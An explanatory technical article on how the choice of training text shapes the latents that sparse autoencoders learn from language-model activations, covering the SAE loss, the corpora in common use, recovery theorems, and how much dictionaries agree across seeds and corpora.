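# How the training text of a sparse autoencoder shapes the features it finds

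## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and where the text comes in

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Many of the parts look like concepts. In an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one part responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of brain science. To get activity from a language model, researchers have to choose text and run the model on it. They then use the parts to describe the model, so it matters how much of what they find comes from the text rather than the model.

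### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the components of each layer take a running vector, called the residual stream, as input and add their outputs to it. This vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). An SAE typically works on one layer, so a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand activations to train on.

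Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents more properties than its activations have dimensions. On this view, each property, called a feature, has a direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. Cunningham and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of a few unknown "ground truth" features, and they want a learned direction to match each one. The match can't be checked directly, because nobody has a list of the true features of a working language model.

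### The two halves of the network and the loss

The standard design has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

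ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$ plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The $M$ directions together are called the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its direction $d_i$ and its activation $f_i(x)$ on each token. Many papers also call latents "features". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms, because a study has to establish whether a latent matches anything in the model.

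Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x) \Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that favors using few latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The directions must have length one because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions. Later designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of latents on each token, those with the largest values. BatchTopK fixes the average number per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

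The text comes in through $\mathcal{D}$, the collection of activations over which the average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken. Researchers produce these activations by running a corpus of text through the model. This corpus need not be the text that trained the model. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, but a different corpus produces different activations and therefore a different average.

Suppose that a feature adds 50 to the squared error whenever it is present and no latent covers it. If the feature occurs on one token in a million in web text, leaving it out adds 0.00005 to the average error, and almost any other use of a latent would reduce the error more. If it occurs on one token in a hundred when the same model reads chat transcripts, leaving it out adds 0.5, so training is much more likely to produce a latent for it.

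There is some evidence that the match between corpus and use matters. Shi and colleagues review a test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in which the model had to complete sentences with the right person's name. SAEs trained on such sentences approached the performance of a dictionary built by hand for the task, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every measure. The narrow SAEs had also received more tuning, so the corpus may not explain the whole difference. In work on vision models, *IRIS* (2026) treats the choice of data as part of the method. The study tests orientation with striped gratings but fits its dictionaries to a separate image collection, so that they match the distribution the model computes with.

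### The usual corpora

The research group EleutherAI compiled the Pile, 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, for training language models. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the sources' weights: 18.1% filtered web pages, 14.4% biomedical articles, 12.1% books from a single collection, 10.0% pages linked by Reddit users, 9.0% scientific preprints, 7.6% computer code and 6.1% US court opinions. The rest includes patents, subtitles, emails and chat-room logs.

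SlimPajama has a larger share of web text. Its makers removed duplicates and very short documents from an earlier collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, which left about 627 billion. *SlimPajama-DC* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52.2% of the dataset comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 26.7% from C4, a filtered extract of the same archive. Code, books, preprints, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange each supply between 3% and 6%.

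FineWeb contains only web pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, drew 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, keeping pages that a classifier rated as English and using a blocklist to exclude adult sites. The collection has since grown, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that it has more than 18.5 trillion tokens.

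LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations that about 210,000 people held with 25 chat models on a free website between April and August 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, found that most questions concerned coding and software. They kept the roughly 5% of conversations that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe, for use in safety research. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that visitors came largely to probe and compare models, so adversarial and explicit prompts are over-represented. Models wrote about three quarters of the text, since the average prompt has 69.5 tokens and the average reply 214.5. By contrast, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, describe the Pile as human-authored. Nearly half of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations are with a single model, Vicuna-13B.

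The contrast between web text and chat logs matters because language models come in two versions. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. A chat model has been trained further to follow instructions and converse, and in use it mostly processes transcripts with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries on activations from the chat model, but their corpus resembled parts of the pretraining text and included neither such transcripts nor images, which they list as a limitation. Some latents still fired on chat transcripts, and some fired on pictures of the same things they responded to in text, so a dictionary's latents can respond to kinds of input that were absent from its corpus.

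The name of a corpus also gives little indication of how much of it an SAE was trained on. Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries on the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, about 7 million activations. According to Shi and colleagues, more recent protocols use 500 million tokens for one dictionary. Even that would be one token in 30,000 of FineWeb as first released, so anything rare in the full corpus may be missing from the sample.

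### Measuring a dictionary

Three numbers appear in almost every SAE study.

**L0** is the average number of latents active per token. If 40 latents are active on one token, 60 on the next and 80 on a third, L0 over those three tokens is 60.

**Explained variance** is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE rebuilds. For example, if one-dimensional activations have the values 2, 4 and 6, their mean is 4 and their squared distances from it add up to 8. If the SAE returns 3, 4 and 5, its squared errors add up to 2, so it explains 1 − 2/8, or 75%, of the variance.

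**Loss recovered** measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. For example, if the model's prediction loss (lower is better) is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE's output, and 8.0 with zeros in place of the activation, the SAE has recovered 1 − (3.2 − 3.0)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 96%. Some studies use the average activation instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 5.0, the same SAE would score 90%, so scores from the two conventions are not comparable.

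For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 and at least 65% explained variance, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. A dictionary can explain much of the variance and still miss what affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the region around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

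All these figures also depend on the text used for the evaluation. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, computes L0 and loss recovered on 128-token stretches of OpenWebText, another collection of web pages. A good score there does not guarantee a good score on chat transcripts or court opinions. The number of "dead" latents, the ones that never fire, depends on the text too. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead by this measure. A latent for something that appears once in a hundred million tokens would probably have been counted as dead.

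### How latents get their names

Training produces directions without labels. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts in the SAE's own dataset that activate a latent most strongly. Cunningham and colleagues automated this step by having a language model write a description from a sample of activating text, then use the description to predict the latent's activations on other text. They scored the latent's interpretability by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

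The corpus therefore affects both how the dictionary is fitted and how its latents are labelled. One latent of Claude 3 Sonnet shows how labels based on the corpus can miss part of what a latent does. Its strongest examples were lines of dialogue from interviews, games and stories, each starting with a speaker's name and a colon. It also fired robustly on chat transcripts, which the corpus lacked. When the researchers set the latent to a strongly negative value and asked Claude who it was, the model replied that it was a person. They speculate that the latent plays an important part in the model's persona as an assistant, which would be hard to guess from the dialogue examples alone.

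### An older version of the question

The method grew out of research on vision. In the 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, Bruno Olshausen and David Field cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and searched for a set of patterns from which they could rebuild each patch using only a few. Their loss, like an SAE's, combined squared error with a penalty for using many patterns. The patterns they found were small, slanted, edge-like filters, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals.

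The calculation used no brain recordings, so strictly speaking the filters describe photographs. Extending the result to the visual system requires the further assumption that the cortex has adapted to encode such scenes sparsely, which one can doubt while still accepting the filters. Photographs of only printed pages would presumably have produced different filters without any change in the cortex.

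*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that SAEs use the same mathematical template with activations in place of images. This is an improvement because the network being studied now helps determine the data. But the text still affects the data too. A phrase that recurs often in the corpus produces similar activations each time, even in a network with random weights.

### Omission, redrawing and text artefacts

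Dependence on the corpus can take three forms, and they call for different responses.

An **omission** is a feature of the model that has no latent in the dictionary because it rarely occurs in the SAE's training text. For example, a chat model may well have a direction for declining harmful requests, but an SAE trained on FineWeb, which contains few assistant-style refusals, may have no latent for it. The direction then ends up in the reconstruction error or scattered across other latents. Failing to find a refusal latent in this dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such direction, and a monitor built on the dictionary's latents would miss refusals. Training the SAE on more suitable text may fix the problem.

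**Redrawing** means that the corpus changes how features are merged or divided among latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In a corpus of court opinions, for example, legal subject matter and formal style always appear together. A single latent can cover both, with a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents would incur. Turning that latent down to suppress legal content will then also make the prose less formal. If the corpus also includes forum posts in which people joke about their landlords, legal subject matter sometimes appears without formal style, and the autoencoder can learn a separate latent for each. Dictionary size also affects how features are divided, through feature splitting (several narrow latents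 replace a broad one) and feature absorption (a general latent doesn't activate where a specific one has taken over its direction).

A **text artefact** is a latent that reflects a regularity of the corpus but doesn't correspond to anything the model uses in its computation. The chat logs are a plausible source. When Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts into 20 topics, two of the clusters contained many near-copies of the same template, perhaps submitted in bulk by scripts. An SAE could lower its average error by using a latent to represent such a template, and that latent would fire reliably and be easy to describe. Anyone who listed it among the model's concepts would be mistaking a pattern in what a few people submitted to a website in 2023 for something the model uses. Its activating texts and label would look as convincing as those of a real feature, so telling the two apart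 requires an experiment that intervenes on the model or replaces it.

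## What theory says about which features a corpus can reveal

Omission and redrawing both follow from the loss that an SAE minimises, and a little algebra shows when to expect them. It starts from the usual assumption that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength that is zero on most tokens:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i a_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of features in the model, $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i \ge 0$ is its strength on the current token. We assume for now that the directions are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are at right angles to each other. This assumption keeps the sums simple, but it can't hold in a model with more features than dimensions.

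### Why rare features drop out

Suppose an SAE has no latent for feature $i$ and rebuilds everything else perfectly. Its error on a token is $z_i a_i$, which has squared length $z_i^2$. If the feature is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and $s_i$ is the average of $z_i^2$ over those tokens, then the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] = p_i s_i$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the errors from missing features add up. If each of the $M$ latents covers one feature, the total error is smallest when they cover the $M$ features with the largest products $p_i s_i$. A rare feature can still be among these if it is strong enough, since doubling its strength makes up for a fourfold drop in frequency.

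The following numbers are invented for illustration. A model has four features, and the SAE has room for three latents.

| Feature | Mean squared strength | Share of web tokens | Cost of omission on web text | Share of chat tokens | Cost of omission on chat text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place names | 20 | 3% | 0.6 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Dates | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Prices | 30 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
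| Declining a request | 60 | 0.01% | 0.006 | 1% | 0.6 |

On web text, the dictionary with the lowest error has no latent for declining a request. It misses only 0.006 out of a total of 1.306, so it would look nearly perfect in a test on more web text. On chat text, the same dictionary misses 0.6 out of 0.93, or about 65%. An SAE trained on chat text would have a latent for declining but none for prices. Each dictionary has the lowest possible error on its own corpus but lacks a feature the model has.

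The sparsity penalty in the real loss changes this calculation. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best activation for a feature of strength $z$ is $z - \lambda/2$, and having the latent lowers the loss by $(z - \lambda/2)^2$. A feature whose strength never exceeds $\lambda/2$ therefore gets no latent, however common it is.

The decoder's constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ can supply a feature's average strength on every token, which matters for very common features. The error from having no latent for the feature is then the variance of $z_i$ rather than its mean square. These are almost equal for a rare feature, but the variance is zero for a feature that is present at the same strength on every token. An SAE trained only on court opinions might have no latent for legal text, because the constant already accounts for it.

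### Features that always appear together

Suppose two features with orthonormal directions $a$ and $b$ are always active together, both at strength $z$. They contribute $z(a+b)$ to the activation. Two separate latents can reconstruct this exactly, with a penalty of $2\lambda z$. A single latent along the unit vector $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ can also reconstruct it exactly. Its activation is $\sqrt{2}z$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda z$, which is 29% less. Merging the two latents also frees one to represent something else. In a TopK SAE, the merged latent uses one of the allowed active latents instead of two.

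The corpus gives no sign that anything is wrong. But suppose a new text contains $a$ alone, at strength $z$. The closest that the merged latent can get to $za$ is

$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{z}{2}a + \frac{z}{2}b$$

This has squared length $z^2/2$, half that of the original. The reconstruction also contains some of $b$, which is absent from the text. When the two features have unequal strengths, the merged latent loses more of the weaker one. If $b$ had always been a third as strong as $a$, the latent would recover 90% of the squared length of $a$ when $a$ appears alone, but only 10% of the squared length of $b$ when $b$ appears alone.

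An SAE can merge two features even if the corpus sometimes separates them. Suppose all strengths are 1 and one of the pair appears without the other on a share $q$ of tokens. Merging them then adds $q/2$ to the expected error, which is 0.00005 if $q$ is one in 10,000. Leaving out a third feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 would add 0.0001, so the error is lower if the SAE merges the pair and uses the freed latent for the third feature. A wider dictionary would have room for all three.

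If two features always appear together, widening the SAE doesn't help separate them. The SAE trains only on activations, and these contain the sum $a+b$ but never $a$ or $b$ alone. Any other two directions with the same sum, such as $0.7a + 0.2b$ and $0.3a + 0.8b$, would give the same activations on this corpus, and therefore the same loss for every dictionary. Letting the two strengths vary independently while both features stay active helps only a little. The activations then fill a wedge between $a$ and $b$, but two directions that span a slightly wider wedge can reconstruct them just as exactly. Changing the reconstruction loss or adding more text of the same kind doesn't supply the missing information. Researchers need text in which the features appear separately, or an experiment that changes the activation along one candidate direction and measures the effect on the model's output.

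### A theory with a fixed list of features

These calculations show how an SAE can miss or merge features, but not whether the latents it does learn match the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues cited earlier experiments and proofs showing that a reconstruction loss with a sparsity penalty can recover the features that generated the data. But in practice, a dictionary may be far too small for the model, and its training corpus may be unrepresentative. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studies what such a dictionary can still recover.

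They start from a postulate. For every possible input, the activation is exactly a sum of the form above, with at most $K$ of the $N$ features active. The directions no longer have to be at right angles, but they must satisfy

$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list of strengths $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, where $A$ is the matrix of directions. In other words, no small group of directions can nearly cancel out. This gives every activation only one sparse description. If two lists with at most $K$ active features each produced the same activation, their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries and would produce a vector of length zero. By the inequality, the difference must then be zero. The condition allows many more features than dimensions, and random directions satisfy it with high probability if the number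 of dimensions grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Peng and colleagues call features of this kind atoms.

Their uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly. It assumes that every group of $K$ atoms occurs together on some of the model's inputs, at strengths varied enough that the activations don't all fall into a few smaller subspaces. Any exact dictionary then needs at least $K$ active latents on some inputs. If it has $N$ latents and never uses more than $K$ at once, it must consist of the atoms themselves, possibly in a different order. If it has fewer than $N$ latents, it must use at least $2K$ at once on some inputs. Earlier proofs, such as one by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein in 2006, compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

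A small example shows why richness matters. Suppose $K$ is 2 and three of the atoms stand for tennis, England and France. Activations for tennis in England lie in one plane, and those for tennis in France lie in another. A rival dictionary with at most two active latents has finitely many pairs of latents. Finitely many lines can't cover a plane, so each plane must have a pair that spans it. The two planes meet in a line along the tennis direction, so the two pairs must share a latent on that line. If tennis only ever appeared with England, only one plane would contain tennis, and many directions in it would fit the activations equally well. The co-occurrence problem therefore also arises in a model whose directions need not be orthogonal.

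Another of their theorems, which holds for almost every choice of directions, gives a minimum number of latents that an exact dictionary must use at once on some inputs. This minimum rises with the share of latents removed. If activations have 1,024 dimensions and the dictionary has 10% fewer latents than there are atoms, it must use at least 104 at once on some inputs. Real SAEs avoid this by accepting some error, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them.

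### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues' main result covers these small, inexact dictionaries. Rank the atoms by how often they are active in the corpus, so that $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_N$, and add up the frequencies of all those beyond the first $M$:

$$T(M) = \sum_{j=M+1}^{N} p_j$$

Take an SAE with $M$ latents, at most $K$ of them active, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. If the corpus meets some conditions on how atoms combine, the SAE recovers every atom for which

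$$p_i \ge C\, T(M)$$

Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and, with a suitable threshold, is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on $K$, the conditions and how close the match has to be, but not on $M$ or $N$. Widening the dictionary shrinks $T(M)$, so the SAE recovers a longer stretch of the ranking, starting from the most common atom.

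The proof extends the frequency argument. A dictionary could contain the $M$ most common atoms, and its expected error would be at most $K$ times $T(M)$. If a trained SAE's error is nearly as low, it can rebuild only a small share of the corpus badly. Any atom more common than that share must also appear in text that the SAE rebuilds well. Peng and colleagues show that for each combination of atoms in this text, one group of latents spans almost the same space as those atoms. They then compare overlapping groups to isolate single atoms, as in the tennis example. The ranking depends only on frequency because they assume all strengths lie between 0 and 1 and have a similar spread. Without that assumption, strength would matter too, as it does in $p_i s_i$.

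The guarantee is numerically weak. Suppose the frequency of the atom at rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$ and, optimistically, $C = 1$. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, $T(M)$ is then about 1/16,384 on the same scale, so the theorem covers roughly the 128 most common atoms. A dictionary a hundred times wider would cover only ten times as many. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover a much larger share in simulations, and they hope for a stronger theorem. The current theorem implies nothing about atoms below the threshold, whose latents may be accurate, merged or missing.

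Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of the theorems, used AI to prove the final versions, and then reviewed and edited the proofs. They also published verifications in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

### Conditions that a narrow corpus breaks

The recovery principle requires that, whenever one atom is active, any other given atom be absent with probability at least some fixed $\rho > 0$. In the earlier example of court opinions, $\rho$ is zero for legal subject matter and formal style, so the theorem does not apply. A broader corpus may contain a little informal legal text, which would make $\rho$ small but positive. In the proof, $C$ grows in proportion to $1/\rho$ once $\rho$ is small. An atom that appears without its companion in 1% of its occurrences must therefore be about ten times as common as one that does so in 10%.

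A single inseparable pair does limited damage, because the proof isolates each atom using only pairs that include it. Legal content and formal style can therefore merge without affecting the result for place names. An atom that is active throughout the corpus is a bigger problem, because no other atom ever appears without it. The decoder's constant can absorb this atom if its strength is steady, but otherwise parts of its direction can end up in other latents.

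Among inputs with the same active atoms, every combination of activation strengths must also occur, and none may be too common. Many copies of a template violate this requirement because they activate the same atoms in almost the same proportions each time. An SAE can then use one latent for the whole template. A text artefact can arise this way even in a model that satisfies the postulate, because the postulate describes activations across all inputs and the SAE learns only from those in the corpus.

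The theorem also assumes that every input has exactly $K$ active atoms and that the SAE can use up to $K$ latents per input. Researchers don't know $K$, and repetitive or specialised text could activate a different number of atoms from ordinary prose. Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest that the limit on latents need not match the number of active atoms exactly, but if the limit is too low, training favours merging atoms even when the corpus separates them.

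When a corpus does meet these conditions, changing its mix of topics changes which atoms are common enough for the guarantee. The autoencoder can then omit rarer atoms, but the latents for atoms that are common in both mixes point in nearly the same directions.

### Parents and children

Many features are more specific versions of others. Any text about dogs is also about pets, so a "dog" atom never appears without a "pet" atom, and the separation condition fails even on a broad corpus. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the recovery principle for families with one parent and two children. The parent is active whenever a child is, exactly one child is active at a time, and each child has at least some fixed chance of being the active one. Different families still have to separate from each other. An SAE then recovers all three members of a family if the parent's frequency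 is at least a constant times $T(M/3)$, which is now the sum of the parents' frequencies over all families except the $M/3$ most common. $M$ is divided by three because each family needs three latents.

This version covers when latents activate, but not their directions, because the directions are no longer unique. For any $t \ge 0$,

$$z_{\text{pet}}\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}} = (z_{\text{pet}} + t z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}} - t a_{\text{pet}})$$

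Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activation using two latents each, with the latents active on the same texts in both, even though the second latent points in a different direction in each dictionary. Researchers who compare dictionaries by direction alone may therefore fail to match two latents that respond to exactly the same texts.

This version can also fail on a narrow corpus. On a forum for dog breeders, "dog" may be the only child of "pet" that occurs. The two atoms are then always active together, and one latent can represent both. On a forum about pets in general, mentions of cats would activate "pet" without "dog", which would distinguish the two atoms.

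### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues draw three predictions from the theory. Many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger dictionary trained on the same corpus. Dictionaries trained on two different corpora should share latents for the atoms that are common in both. A large enough dictionary should contain both parents and children, even if the parents disappear at intermediate sizes. They tested the predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, and suggest testing them on residual streams next.

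The second prediction matters most for the choice of corpus, but it only sets a minimum number of matched latents. Suppose the theorem guarantees 100 atoms on each of two corpora, and 60 of these are the same. The two dictionaries must then have at least 60 matched latents, however many they contain altogether. If the corpora share no atoms above both thresholds, the guaranteed number is zero, so a low match rate between two very different corpora would not refute the theory.

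### When two training runs should agree

Part of the difference between dictionaries has nothing to do with changing the corpus. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare an SAE trained on a full sample of activations with one trained on a random fraction of it. They prove that the two sets of latents become identical, apart from their order, as the sample grows without limit, provided that four assumptions hold:

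- Both runs minimise the same loss, with the same design and the same weighting of the data.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss over the whole corpus.
- Training gets as close as required to the lowest loss on its sample.
- The features are identifiable, meaning that only one set of latents, apart from reordering, achieves the lowest expected loss, and any clearly different set does measurably worse.

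The proof is short. Let $R$ be the expected loss of the SAE after training and $R^{*}$ the lowest possible. Let $\alpha$ be the largest gap, for any setting of the weights, between the average loss on the sample and the expected loss. Let $\eta$ be the amount by which training misses the lowest loss on the sample. Then

$$R \le R^{*} + 2\alpha + \eta$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\eta$ is 0.02. The SAE's loss is then within 0.04 of the minimum. If every clearly different set of latents has a loss at least 0.1 above the minimum, the SAE can't have learned any of them. But if some very different set has a loss only 0.005 above the minimum, training could end there, and two runs could have almost equal losses but quite different latents.

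Ghosh and colleagues assume identifiability rather than deriving it from properties of a language model. This assumption can fail in simple cases. If two features have the same product $p_i s_i$ and compete for the last free latent, two different dictionaries share the lowest loss. Peng and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it covers only the common atoms. The theorem applies to an SAE whose loss is within a constant factor of the best. Ghosh and colleagues' result covers every latent, but it holds only if training finds the optimum.

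The theorem doesn't apply to a change of corpus, because the two runs would weight the data differently. Even with unlimited text and perfect training, SAEs trained on web pages and on chat logs could learn different dictionaries. The weighting can also change while the text stays the same. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were far apart instead of choosing them at random, the average length of the selected activations in the model Gemma-2-2B rose by 19% to 29%, depending on how many they kept. So to measure the effect of a corpus, researchers also need to know how much two dictionaries trained on the same corpus differ.

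### If the model has no fixed list of features

All of Peng and colleagues' results depend on the postulate, which may be false. They note that SAE latents vary so much in practice that a reader could take the strength of the uniqueness theorem as evidence against the postulate. They use the recovery principle to reconcile the theorem with this variation.

The list of features might have no practical end. In the earlier example, frequencies fell as $1/i^2$. If they fell only as $1/i$ and the model had a million atoms, the combined frequency of the atoms beyond the first 16,384 would be about four times that of the most common atom. The theorem would guarantee nothing in that case, even with $C = 1$ and a model that satisfied the postulate perfectly. The common atoms might still be recoverable, but the proof would give no reason to expect that.

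Other critics doubt that features are single directions. Researchers have found, for instance, that a model's representations of the days of the year often form a circle. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary single-direction features can produce such a shape if their strengths change together. In one of their dictionaries, they found twelve month-related latents whose activations alone were enough to recover a curved arrangement of the 366 dates. Eight colour latents did something similar for 374 colours. However, Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours after looking through the data.

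This makes the circle compatible with atoms, but we would expect much the same result if the circle were a single two-dimensional feature, because an SAE can approximate a circle by spacing latents around it. With twelve evenly spaced directions, every point is within 15 degrees of the nearest one, so a single latent always recovers at least 93% of the squared length. If the circle were a single feature, the boundaries between neighbouring latents would not correspond to anything in the model.

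Without the postulate, the basic effects of frequency and co-occurrence would remain, since they come from averaging a loss over a corpus. But a latent that appears in dictionaries trained on different corpora would no longer have to be a feature of the model, because it might only reflect language patterns that the corpora share.

The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues would also hold, because it requires only a single best dictionary, whatever the latents represent. If every date is equally common in the corpus, rotating the twelve directions around the circle leaves the loss unchanged, so different training runs can place them differently. If December dates are more common than the rest, one arrangement can have a lower loss than the others. Training runs on that corpus could then agree closely on latents whose positions depend on how often its writers mention each date.

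## Refitting a dictionary with a new seed, more data or another corpus

Researchers can test how much a dictionary depends on its training text by training a second SAE on the same layer of the same model with a different corpus, then counting how many latents reappear. This count is hard to interpret by itself because changing the random seed, which determines the SAE's starting weights, can change more than half of the latents even when the text stays the same. The effect of the corpus is therefore only the change beyond what a new seed causes.

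### Matching latents between two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order. If latents 5 and 900 of an SAE trade places, along with their encoder and decoder weights, the SAE still computes exactly the same thing. Before comparing two dictionaries, researchers therefore have to work out which latents correspond. Most use cosine similarity, which for two directions $u$ and $v$ of length one is

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_k u_k v_k$$

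Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several latents can then share a partner. Suppose one dictionary contains latents A and B, and the other contains C and D. A has a similarity of 0.9 with C, B has a similarity of 0.8 with C, and both have a similarity of 0.2 with D. With a threshold of 0.7, the nearest-neighbour rule matches both A and B to C, so 100% of the first dictionary's latents have a match. A one-to-one rule pairs A with C and B with D, and only the first pair passes the threshold, so 50% have a match.

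One-to-one matching looks for the reordering $\pi$ of the second dictionary that gives the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing of latents between two dictionaries without trying every reordering. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, run it twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They count a latent as shared only if both runs pair it with the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

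A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far closer than chance would produce, but one direction then accounts for only 49% of the squared length of the other. The choice of threshold matters less when similarities fall into a high group and a low group, as Paulo and Belrose found for dictionaries with different seeds, than when many latents lie in between. Ghosh and colleagues compared two BatchTopK dictionaries for the model Qwen3-8B, one trained on 50 million tokens and the other on 500 million. They found 73% of latents shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7, so the same pair could be described as mostly alike or mostly different depending on the threshold.

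Peng and colleagues also use a threshold of 0.7, but compare only decoder directions and look for the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs above it. Their rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Both were trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. They shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30%.

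Training more SAEs gradually produces matches for some of the remaining latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. They attribute the variation to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. The starting weights affect which one training reaches.

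The SAE's design and settings strongly affect how much the latents from different runs overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in those that allowed more active latents per token, and more overlap after longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same L0. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty.

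Peng and colleagues saw the same decline with width in a text-embedding model, gemini-embedding-2. Two seeds shared 92% of latents at a width of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose conclude from their own results that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. In Peng and colleagues' test, though, the number of matched latents rose from 3,564 at a width of 4,096 to 17,856 at 32,768, while the number of unmatched latents rose from about 500 to about 15,000.

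In theory, rare latents should be the least stable, because a dictionary has room for only some of the many rare features. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often appeared under all nine seeds, and those that fired least often appeared under only one. But a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than typical shared ones, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

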